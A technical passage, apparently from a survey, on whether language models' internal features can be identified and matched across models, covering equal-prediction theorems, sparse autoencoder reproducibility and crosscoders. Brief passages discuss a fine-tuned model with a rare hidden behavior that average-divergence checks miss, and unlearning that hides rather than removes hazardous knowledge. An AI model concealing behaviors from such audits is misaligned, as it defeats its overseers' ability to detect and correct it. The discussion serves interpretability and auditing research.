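The diversity condition rules out exclusive features. Suppose model A has a third coordinate, u, and the third entry of every token vector is zero. Then u never affects a prediction, so it could encode anything, such as whether the text is an exam question. Model B could lack this coordinate and still make exactly the same predictions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and also allow models of different sizes. They project the activations and token vectors onto the subspaces that contribute to the inner products. The dimension of such a subspace is the model's effective complexity, which is 2 for the model with the extra coordinate. Two models make equal predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and suitable invertible linear maps connect their projected activations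 and their projected token vectors. The rest of an activation can be any function of the text. A researcher can look for unused dimensions in the last layer by computing the rank of the matrix of token-vector differences from the model's weights.

The title refers to linear properties. In many language models, for example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Multiplying all four vectors by C keeps the differences parallel. Similarly, if a flat boundary separates A's activations on English texts from those on other texts, C turns it into a flat boundary in B. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. Without any conditions, an unused coordinate like u could change between "easy" and "easiest" but not between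 "lucky" and "luckiest", so the two differences would no longer be parallel.

Angles and lengths are not preserved. In the three-token example, C turns the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. So if a researcher finds that two features have perpendicular directions in one model, the same features may not have perpendicular directions in another model with the same behavior.

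### Predictions that are almost equal

Two real models never make exactly the same predictions. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between A's and B's probability for every token and averages these values, weighting each token by its probability in A. It then averages the results over texts. A KL divergence of zero means that the predictions are equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tiny divergence does not imply nearly linear agreement between the activations.

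A small version of their construction has four kinds of text, each with one city as the right next word. The activation on a text points in the direction of its city, and each token vector is ten times that direction:

| City | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Rome | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Oslo | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cairo | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models give the right city a probability of about 99.99% on every text, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. However, no linear map takes A's activations to B's. The Paris and Oslo activations are opposite in A, so any linear map would send them to opposite points, but they are at right angles in B.

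The models assign different probabilities to the wrong answers. On a Paris text, A gives Rome a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while B gives it about 1 in 500 million. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability. Doubling the length of the token vectors reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004, even though the activations stay the same and the log-odds differ even more. Nielsen and colleagues show that lengthening the vectors can make the divergence as small as one likes. So on data with one label per input, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different activations.

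They found a similar pattern in trained networks. Some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. Language models may be less prone to this because an ordinary sentence has many plausible continuations, so the KL divergence constrains more of the log-odds, though prompts with a single right answer are closer to the example.

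Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It is based on log-probabilities relative to a reference and their variance across inputs and tokens, and it gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, their M-dimensional representations differ by at most 2Mε, up to a linear map, on a dissimilarity measure the paper also defines. This requires the models to be very close when M is large. With 4,096 dimensions, ε has to be about 0.00001 to bring the bound down to 0.1. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

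### Layers before the last

Researchers usually compare middle layers, whose activations pass through more nonlinear layers before being multiplied by the token vectors. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the two models' activations at these layers approximately match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

Let f be the part of the network up to the middle layer and g the rest, and suppose that g_A(f_A(x)) = g_B(f_B(x)) for every text. If g_B is invertible, the function

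T = g_B⁻¹ ∘ g_A

turns A's middle activations into B's. Without further assumptions, T could be any smooth invertible function, including the swirls that defeated nonlinear ICA. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume that g nearly preserves distances. A short step of length 1 in the middle layer must become a step of length between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L in the output, for some small L. T then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances exactly is a combination of rotation, reflection and shift, and known theorems limit how far a map that nearly preserves them can be from such a combination. The resulting bound is

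ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two activations and c depends on the number of dimensions.

The bound goes to zero as L does, but it is too loose to apply to a real model. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so if g distorts distances by 1%, ε is 2.7 times the largest distance between any two activations, and the theorem rules out nothing.

Two other assumptions are questionable for language models. The first is that the later layers discard no information. A feature that the middle layer represents but the output ignores, much like the coordinate u, violates this assumption. The second is that the activations fill a convex region, meaning that every point between two possible activations is also a possible activation. This is unlikely if features are sparse and some never occur together.

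Nelson and colleagues' application of the theorem to language models also has a gap. They treat the final activation as the output of g. The proof requires the two models' outputs to be equal, but equal predictions determine the final activation only up to a linear map. If the layer in question is the final layer, g does nothing and L is zero, so the theorem would imply that final activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The model with the tenfold stretch is a counterexample. Using the log-odds as the output could repair the argument, since these are equal, but then the step from final activations to log-odds would also have to nearly preserve distances.

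A second theorem adds whitening and ICA. If two models' activations agree up to a linear map with error ε, their ICA components agree up to order and sign with an error of at most Kε + K'ε², where K and K' don't depend on ε. The theorem requires ICA's objective to have a clear best solution, which small changes to the activations then can't move far, but it doesn't require the features to be independent. The components are therefore statistically identifiable, though they may not be the true features. Nelson and colleagues show that they are with a third theorem, which assumes independent non-Gaussian factors, a data-generating process that nearly preserves distances, and a model that reconstructs its input perfectly.

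They tested the role of distances on pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. The closer the decoders came to preserving distances, the better a rotation aligned the two models, as predicted. They then compared pretrained models that had the same architecture, or in one case different sizes, and had been trained separately on the same data. The table gives the average error left after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between two activations:

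| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Best rotation and scale | Best linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Masked autoencoders are networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. A linear map aligned them closely, and ICA achieved 59% and 38% of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering. This is a respectable result because ICA was applied to each model separately, whereas the rotation was fitted using paired activations.

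The language models did worse. Their error after linear alignment was 13% of the largest distance, which doesn't seem small when most distances are well below the largest, though Nelson and colleagues call the alignment excellent. ICA achieved only 25% of the rotation's improvement, and its components matched across the two models hardly better than the raw coordinates did. The errors were also measured on the models' training data, so they are probably lower than they would be on new data. The activations came from the layer just before the output, where the older linear theorem already applies, so the experiment doesn't test the new theorem on the middle layers of a language model.

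### Neurons as a preferred basis

The ambiguity might be smaller for neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single number. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Rotating a layer of neurons therefore changes what the network computes. In the residual stream, we can cancel the effect of a rotation by adjusting the surrounding weight matrices, apart from some details of normalization.

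Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, consider plain ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. They prove that every such architecture has a set of weights that the network's function determines up to this reordering and rescaling, and that the same is true of all weights close enough to that set.

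"Most" in the title refers to architectures, not to trained networks. The same paper constructs other regions of weights where further changes don't affect the network's output, even though no neuron can be removed. The theorem doesn't show which kind of region training reaches. It also assumes that two networks agree on every possible input, not just realistic ones, and it doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of current language models.

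Even if the neurons are unique, they may not correspond to features, though evidence that many do has grown during 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

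*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, also describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Its sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the same rise in loss is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron is easy to understand, explaining one prediction of a larger model involves many more of them.

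Interpretable neurons don't guarantee a one-to-one match between models either. Cammarata trained versions of an image network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. In the smaller versions, a single neuron detected many kinds of car, while the larger ones used several more specific neurons. Matches may also depend on training history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", and another training run could plausibly have extended it in a different direction. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a researcher matching the feature behind a fact may have to match a group of neurons instead of one.

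### When the predictions differ

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's predictions, so none of the theorems about equal predictions applies to a base model and its fine-tuned version. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that allows for small differences in predictions, but its bound is probably useless after any substantial fine-tuning.

Different predictions don't imply different features. Lengthening the token vector for "sorry" changes how often a model apologizes but leaves all its activations on a given text unchanged. In a more realistic case, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

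Similar predictions also don't imply the same features. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a hidden behavior that appears on one text in 100,000, and the KL divergence is 10 on those texts and zero on all others. The average is 0.0001, less than in the example with the four cities. A researcher who saw only this average would have no reason to suspect a new feature.

Researchers can still fit a linear map between two such models and examine what it fails to predict, as they have done with Llama and Qwen. But equal predictions no longer guarantee that an accurate map exists.

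The log-odds equation remains useful if fine-tuning leaves the token vectors unchanged. Subtracting the base model's equation from that of the fine-tuned model gives

Lᵀ(h_B(x) − h_A(x)) = the change in log-odds on text x,

where L is the matrix of token-vector differences that both models share. If L is invertible, the change in predictions determines the change in the final activation exactly. With A's token vectors from the first table, suppose that the base model's activation on a text is (3, 1) and that fine-tuning raises the log-odds of "dog" by 2. The new activation must be (3, 3). But the difference, (0, 2), could come from an existing feature that has become stronger or from a new feature with the same direction, and the equation can't distinguish between them.

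## One model's activations decomposed more than once

A latent may appear in only one of two models' sparse autoencoder dictionaries because the models represent different things, or because the two training runs divided similar activations in different ways. Researchers can measure how much disagreement training alone produces by training two autoencoders on the same model. Disagreement between dictionaries from different models is evidence of a difference between the models only if it exceeds this baseline.

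### Two random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

Each run numbers its latents arbitrarily, so Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, the rows of W_enc that determine when each latent fires. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

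By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared only 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that doesn't.

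Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from different models, a researcher might have reported that only one model has a feature for these citations.

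Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local minima. If they are right, much of the disagreement is estimation error, as defined in the opening section, and the true features could still be unique.

Starting both dictionaries from the same seed can hide the problem. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between them may partly reflect the shared seed.

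### Why the reported figures differ so much

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Their best results came from TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest entries of each code and set the rest to zero instead of using a sparsity penalty. They also match latents one to one, but they report the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions, with no threshold. This average was 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B.

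An average cosine of 0.82 and a shared fraction of 42% are not on the same scale. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which one pair of dictionaries produces three very different figures. They compared an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations with one trained on 500 million:

- The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents.
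- The average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.45.
- Only 2.2% of latents were shared by Paulo and Belrose's rule.

A cosine of 0.45 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.45 doesn't mean that two latents represent the same thing. In one matched pair from Ghosh and colleagues, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

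*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports several measures, including the fraction of latents whose nearest neighbor in the other run has a cosine similarity above 0.7. Several latents can have the same nearest neighbor, but this makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same shared fraction with nearest neighbors as with one-to-one matching. The choice of threshold affects the fraction much more than the choice between these two methods.

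In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears across runs. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Source | Model and number of latents | Sparsity rule | Measure | Result |
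|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | TopK | Shared latents | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | TopK | Average cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Penalty | Average cosine | 0.47 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | TopK | Stable latents | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Penalty | Stable latents | 81% |

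The sources disagree about which sparsity rule is more reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK far ahead, while Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with a sparsity penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Dead latents, which almost never fire, probably explain part of the disagreement. Training barely moves them, so their directions stay close to random and lower the average agreement across all latents. Song and colleagues saw many of them in their penalty-trained dictionaries. In the GPT-2 experiment, the penalty-trained dictionary also explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity.

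Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.82 is close to a best case. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that setting allowed 20 active latents (k = 20). A larger k generally reduces agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%, although reconstruction improved.

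Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries also agree less, and simulations by Song and colleagues suggest two opposite reasons. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each run recovered the true features well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because they used the spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 true features, agreement was 0.60 because no run could represent every feature and different runs left out different ones. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low score whether the dictionary is too large or too small.

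Training on more data increases the fraction of shared latents, but slowly. In the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, measured against the dictionary trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the latents have stabilized. These figures may be too high, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

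Common latents are much more reproducible than rare ones. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent latents averaged 0.96.

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain the high agreement between TopK dictionaries. They argue that a TopK autoencoder meets the theorem's conditions if it reconstructs perfectly and its encoder recovers every sparse code from the activation that the decoder makes from it. But the number of texts the theorem needs is already astronomical for 100 features with 5 active, and these dictionaries have 16,384 latents with 20 active. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle but can't account for a value of 0.82. Ghosh and colleagues prove a more modest result, that dictionaries trained on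 more and more data converge if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it, but having more data doesn't guarantee either condition.

### The same directions with different codes

All these measures compare the weights of the two autoencoders. An auditor usually wants to know which latents are active on a particular text, and this can differ between autoencoders that have learned identical directions. Suppose both learn (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and at most two latents may be active. The activation (3, 1) can then be coded as (3, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 2.83, 1.41). If one autoencoder returns the first code and the other returns the second, every matched cosine is 1, but the autoencoders share no active latents on this text.

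Nelson and colleagues prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, this can happen at any level of reconstruction error. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, so whether trained autoencoders learn them is an empirical question.

Nelson and colleagues rule them out with an approximate restricted isometry condition, which covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data. For any two texts, the directions of all the latents active on either text must be nearly perpendicular as a group.

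The quantity R estimates how far a dictionary is from the condition. For directions of length one, R is the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the other latents in its group, averaged over the group. A group of two latents with a cosine of 0.5 has R = 0.25. The experiments use groups of 80 latents in 768 dimensions, for which random directions would give an R of about 79/768, or 0.10. A standard TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M had an R of 0.18. Penalizing R during training reduced it to 0.11, so the directions were almost as spread out as random ones. Because R is an average, a low value doesn't rule out a few badly overlapping groups.

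The near-identifiability theorem concerns two autoencoders that both satisfy the condition and reconstruct almost every activation to within an error ε. It adds two assumptions about the codes:

- For any latent, some pairs of texts have that latent and no other in common, and any two latents sometimes occur on texts that have no active latents in common.
- When a given set of latents is active, their strengths vary in every direction.

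The dictionaries and the codes of the two runs then agree up to order and sign, with errors that go to zero as ε does. In the experiments on Pythia-160M, though, ε was too large for the theorem to give a useful bound, with an average squared error of about 15–18% of an activation's squared length. The assumptions are also about the learned codes, not the true features. If dosage advice occurs only in medical texts, the true features "medical text" and "dosage advice" violate the first assumption, but a dictionary that replaces them with "medical text with dosage advice" and "medical text without dosage advice" could satisfy it. The theorem would then guarantee that every run makes the same replacement.

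Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK autoencoder, adding them one at a time. The first lets strengths be negative, so that one latent can cover both a direction and its opposite. The second adds the penalty on R. The third uses a multistep encoder, which computes a code and then revises it over several rounds. Each cell in the table gives the average cosine between matched directions, followed by the overlap of the codes, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

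| Autoencoder | Synthetic, random directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, an image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| + negative strengths | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| + penalty on R | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| + multistep encoder | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

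Each code has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard TopK runs on Pythia-160M share about 23 of them for a typical activation. Allowing negative strengths raises the number shared to about 31. The same change has a larger effect on synthetic data, but that comparison is unfair to TopK because the synthetic features take negative values.

The multistep encoder makes the runs almost identical on the easier synthetic data but less reproducible on both real models, where it also gives the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is optimization, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough. The results fit equally well with the possibility that real activations have many nearly equally good sparse descriptions at the dictionary's size of 4,096, whereas the synthetic data has exactly that many true features. A more flexible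 encoder would then find a different good description of the real activations in each run.

The theory also predicts that a better algorithm for computing codes should make them more consistent. Replacing the simple encoders with a standard search algorithm applied to the learned directions raised the overlap between two runs from 0.49 to 0.91 on synthetic data with negative strengths allowed, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.40 on Pythia-160M. Some of the agreement on real data may therefore come from the encoders' limitations.

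### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different texts

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its latents. Several specific latents often replace a general one. This is called feature splitting, and Dorrell derived it from the training objective. Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is compatible with a fixed set of features, although it seems to be evidence against one.

Their uniqueness theorem covers dictionaries of different sizes, while the earlier ones compare only dictionaries of the same size. Suppose 1,000 features, with at most 10 active on any text, reproduce every activation exactly, and every combination of 10 occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than 10 active latents per text, and a dictionary with fewer than 1,000 latents needs at least 20. A dictionary that does it with 1,000 latents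 and at most 10 active per text must be the original one, apart from the order of the latents. The theorem applies only to dictionaries that satisfy the half of the restricted isometry property that prevents different sparse codes from giving nearly equal activations.

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature, and the recovery principle describes what such a dictionary learns. Features are ranked from most to least common by the share of texts on which they are active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features after the first m. If a dictionary of size m has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every feature whose share is at least a constant times T(m). Common features should therefore appear in small dictionaries and stay in larger ones. The theorem assumes that the researcher has chosen the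 right number of active latents and that any two features sometimes occur apart.

The guarantee is weak. If the share of the r-th most common feature is proportional to 1/r², it covers about √m of a dictionary's m features, ignoring constants, or 64 of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found far more stability than this guarantees. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, about 73% of the directions for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69% for Nvidia's Nemotron model had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

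These results are consistent with the lower agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in wider dictionaries. Most of a small dictionary's latents can reappear in a large one even if many of the large one's rarer latents change from seed to seed.

Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, one made up of datasets built from Wikipedia and another that excluded them. Each pair of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) on the same collections gave at most 15% overlap, with a median of 1%. PCA is a weak baseline, because directions with nearly equal variances mix when the data changes slightly. Training dictionaries with a second seed on the same texts would give a better baseline, because it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the texts.

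Their theory makes a surprising prediction about splitting. A general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the general feature and the specific ones. The table follows latents for text that starts with the letter "a", showing how often the best latent for the whole family fired on three of its members:

| Size of dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
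|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" now covered most of the family. Each pointed partly in the direction of "a", so the general direction was still present in the dictionary. But no single latent fired on the whole family, a pattern called absorption. At the largest size, the dictionary had a latent for "a" as well as one for each pair of letters.

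Different sparsity rules explain why this seems to contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never has separate latents for medical content and for dosage advice that occurs only in medical texts. Dorrell's objective penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, so merging two active latents always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents, and a second latent within that limit adds no penalty. In their experiments, the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones. Whether a dictionary keeps a general feature thus depends on the sparsity rule and its setting, so a researcher should keep both fixed when comparing two models.

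For features nested this way, the recovery theorem guarantees only that some latent fires on the right texts. The specific latent's direction can tilt away from the general latent's direction, so two correct dictionaries may match by activation but not by direction.

Peng and colleagues also compared their two embedding models with each other. Of about 131,000 latents in each dictionary, 11,000 (8%) had a partner in the other with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Without the corresponding figure for two Gemini dictionaries of this size, nobody can say how much of the mismatch comes from differences between the models.

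### Similar directions and similar activations

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons of latents by direction and by activation can disagree completely, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every model activation perfectly. The paper measures activation similarity as the average product of two latents' strengths, divided by the square root of the product of their average squared strengths. This similarity is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

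Suppose a layer stores the strength of praise along one direction, and each dictionary has one latent for praise in book reviews and another for praise in film reviews. All four latents point in the same direction, so the book latent of one dictionary and the film latent of the other have a cosine of 1, but their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose two features have perpendicular directions but always occur together at equal strength. A latent for one feature in the first dictionary and a latent for the other feature in the second have a cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

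Another way to compare two latents is to remove each one's contribution and compare how the model's output changes. If the later layers were linear, this causal similarity would equal the latents' activation similarity times the cosine between their decoder directions after the later layers had transformed them. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect on the output. Latents that never fire together always get a causal similarity of 0, even if they have the same effect when active. Cosines between decoder directions have no meaning for two models with different coordinates, so only activations and effects can be compared.

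One-to-one matching also can't represent splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues replace it with optimal transport. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared strength. A transport plan distributes the weight of every latent in one dictionary over the latents of the other, so that each receiving latent gets exactly its own weight. The algorithm favors plans that move weight between similar latents, with a small extra term that favors spreading the weight out.

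Suppose one dictionary has a latent for medical content, and the other has two latents with that same direction. One is for medical news and has 75% of the energy, and the other is for medical research and has 25%. The plan assigns 75% of the original latent to the news latent and 25% to the research latent. Their activation similarities to the original are √0.75 and √0.25, or about 0.87 and 0.5. One-to-one matching would pair the original with the news latent, and the research latent would appear to be a feature that only one dictionary has.

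Absorption works similarly. Suppose one dictionary has latents for medical content and dosage advice, and the other has latents for "medical without dosage" and "medical with dosage". If 20% of the medical latent's energy falls on texts with dosage advice, the optimal plan sends 80% of it to "medical without dosage" and 20% to "medical with dosage", which also receives the whole dosage latent. This assumes that the two original latents' strengths are proportional wherever both are active. It also ignores the other latents in a full dictionary, which compete for the same weight.

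In a tiny model trained on children's stories, one run had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my", and 98.75% of its weight went to a single latent with the same top words in another run. That weight made up only 55% of the second latent's total, so the second latent also covered something else. Both percentages depend on the texts, the measure of similarity and the size of the extra term, and neither proves that two latents mean the same thing.

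Low-energy latents contribute disproportionately to the disagreement between seeds, as measured by transport cost. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted latents by energy across three language models and two dictionary sizes. The strongest latents, which together held half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the weakest, which held only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%.

### Unstable latents and the space they share

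Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of the activations, not just noise that researchers could discard. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in random directions and 20 more in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in almost every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still recovered similar planes, so the plane was, in the opening section's terms, an identified block without identified components.

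The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable latents captured other runs' unstable latents almost as well as subspaces fitted to those runs did. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents filled 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A reproducible subspace of more than 450 dimensions is much less informative than a reproducible plane, and they don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

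There is also good evidence that stability reflects something about the model. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

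So Song and colleagues seem right about common latents, and Paulo and Belrose seem right about a dictionary as a whole. A latent that reappears in nearly every run is a product of the data and the training method, not the random seed. It may still differ from the model's true features, because every run can absorb a general feature in the same way.

Rare latents are still hard to compare across two models. Suppose a researcher looks for a latent from model B's dictionary in ten dictionaries trained on model A with different seeds. If A has the feature and each run has a 75% chance of finding it, the average in the GPT-2 experiment, all ten will miss it only about once in a million cases. If the chance is 5%, all ten will miss it 60% of the time. Finding nothing is then very weak evidence that A lacks the feature, which matters for safety audits because the behaviors auditors look for may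 be rare. Unstable latents have little average effect on the model's predictions, but an average over ordinary text can hide a rare behavior.

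## The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B

Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries is unreliable, since even two dictionaries of the same model differ. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Minder, Dumas and colleagues applied it to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They found that about two thirds of the latents that seemed new in the chat model stood for something the base model also represented.

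### One code and two decoders

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one code:

z = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_chat h_chat + b)

Each latent j has one entry in the code, z_j, and two decoder vectors. It adds z_j d_base,j to the reconstruction of the base activation and z_j d_chat,j to that of the chat activation. For one text, the training loss is

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j z_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖),

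where ĥ denotes a reconstruction. The last term is the usual sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, with each strength multiplied by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Without these lengths, the network could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of the two decoder vectors in all their experiments. They could instead have used the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). They note that this gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but suggest it only for applications where finding features specific to one model is unimportant.

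Earlier sections used the plain ratio of the two lengths as the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

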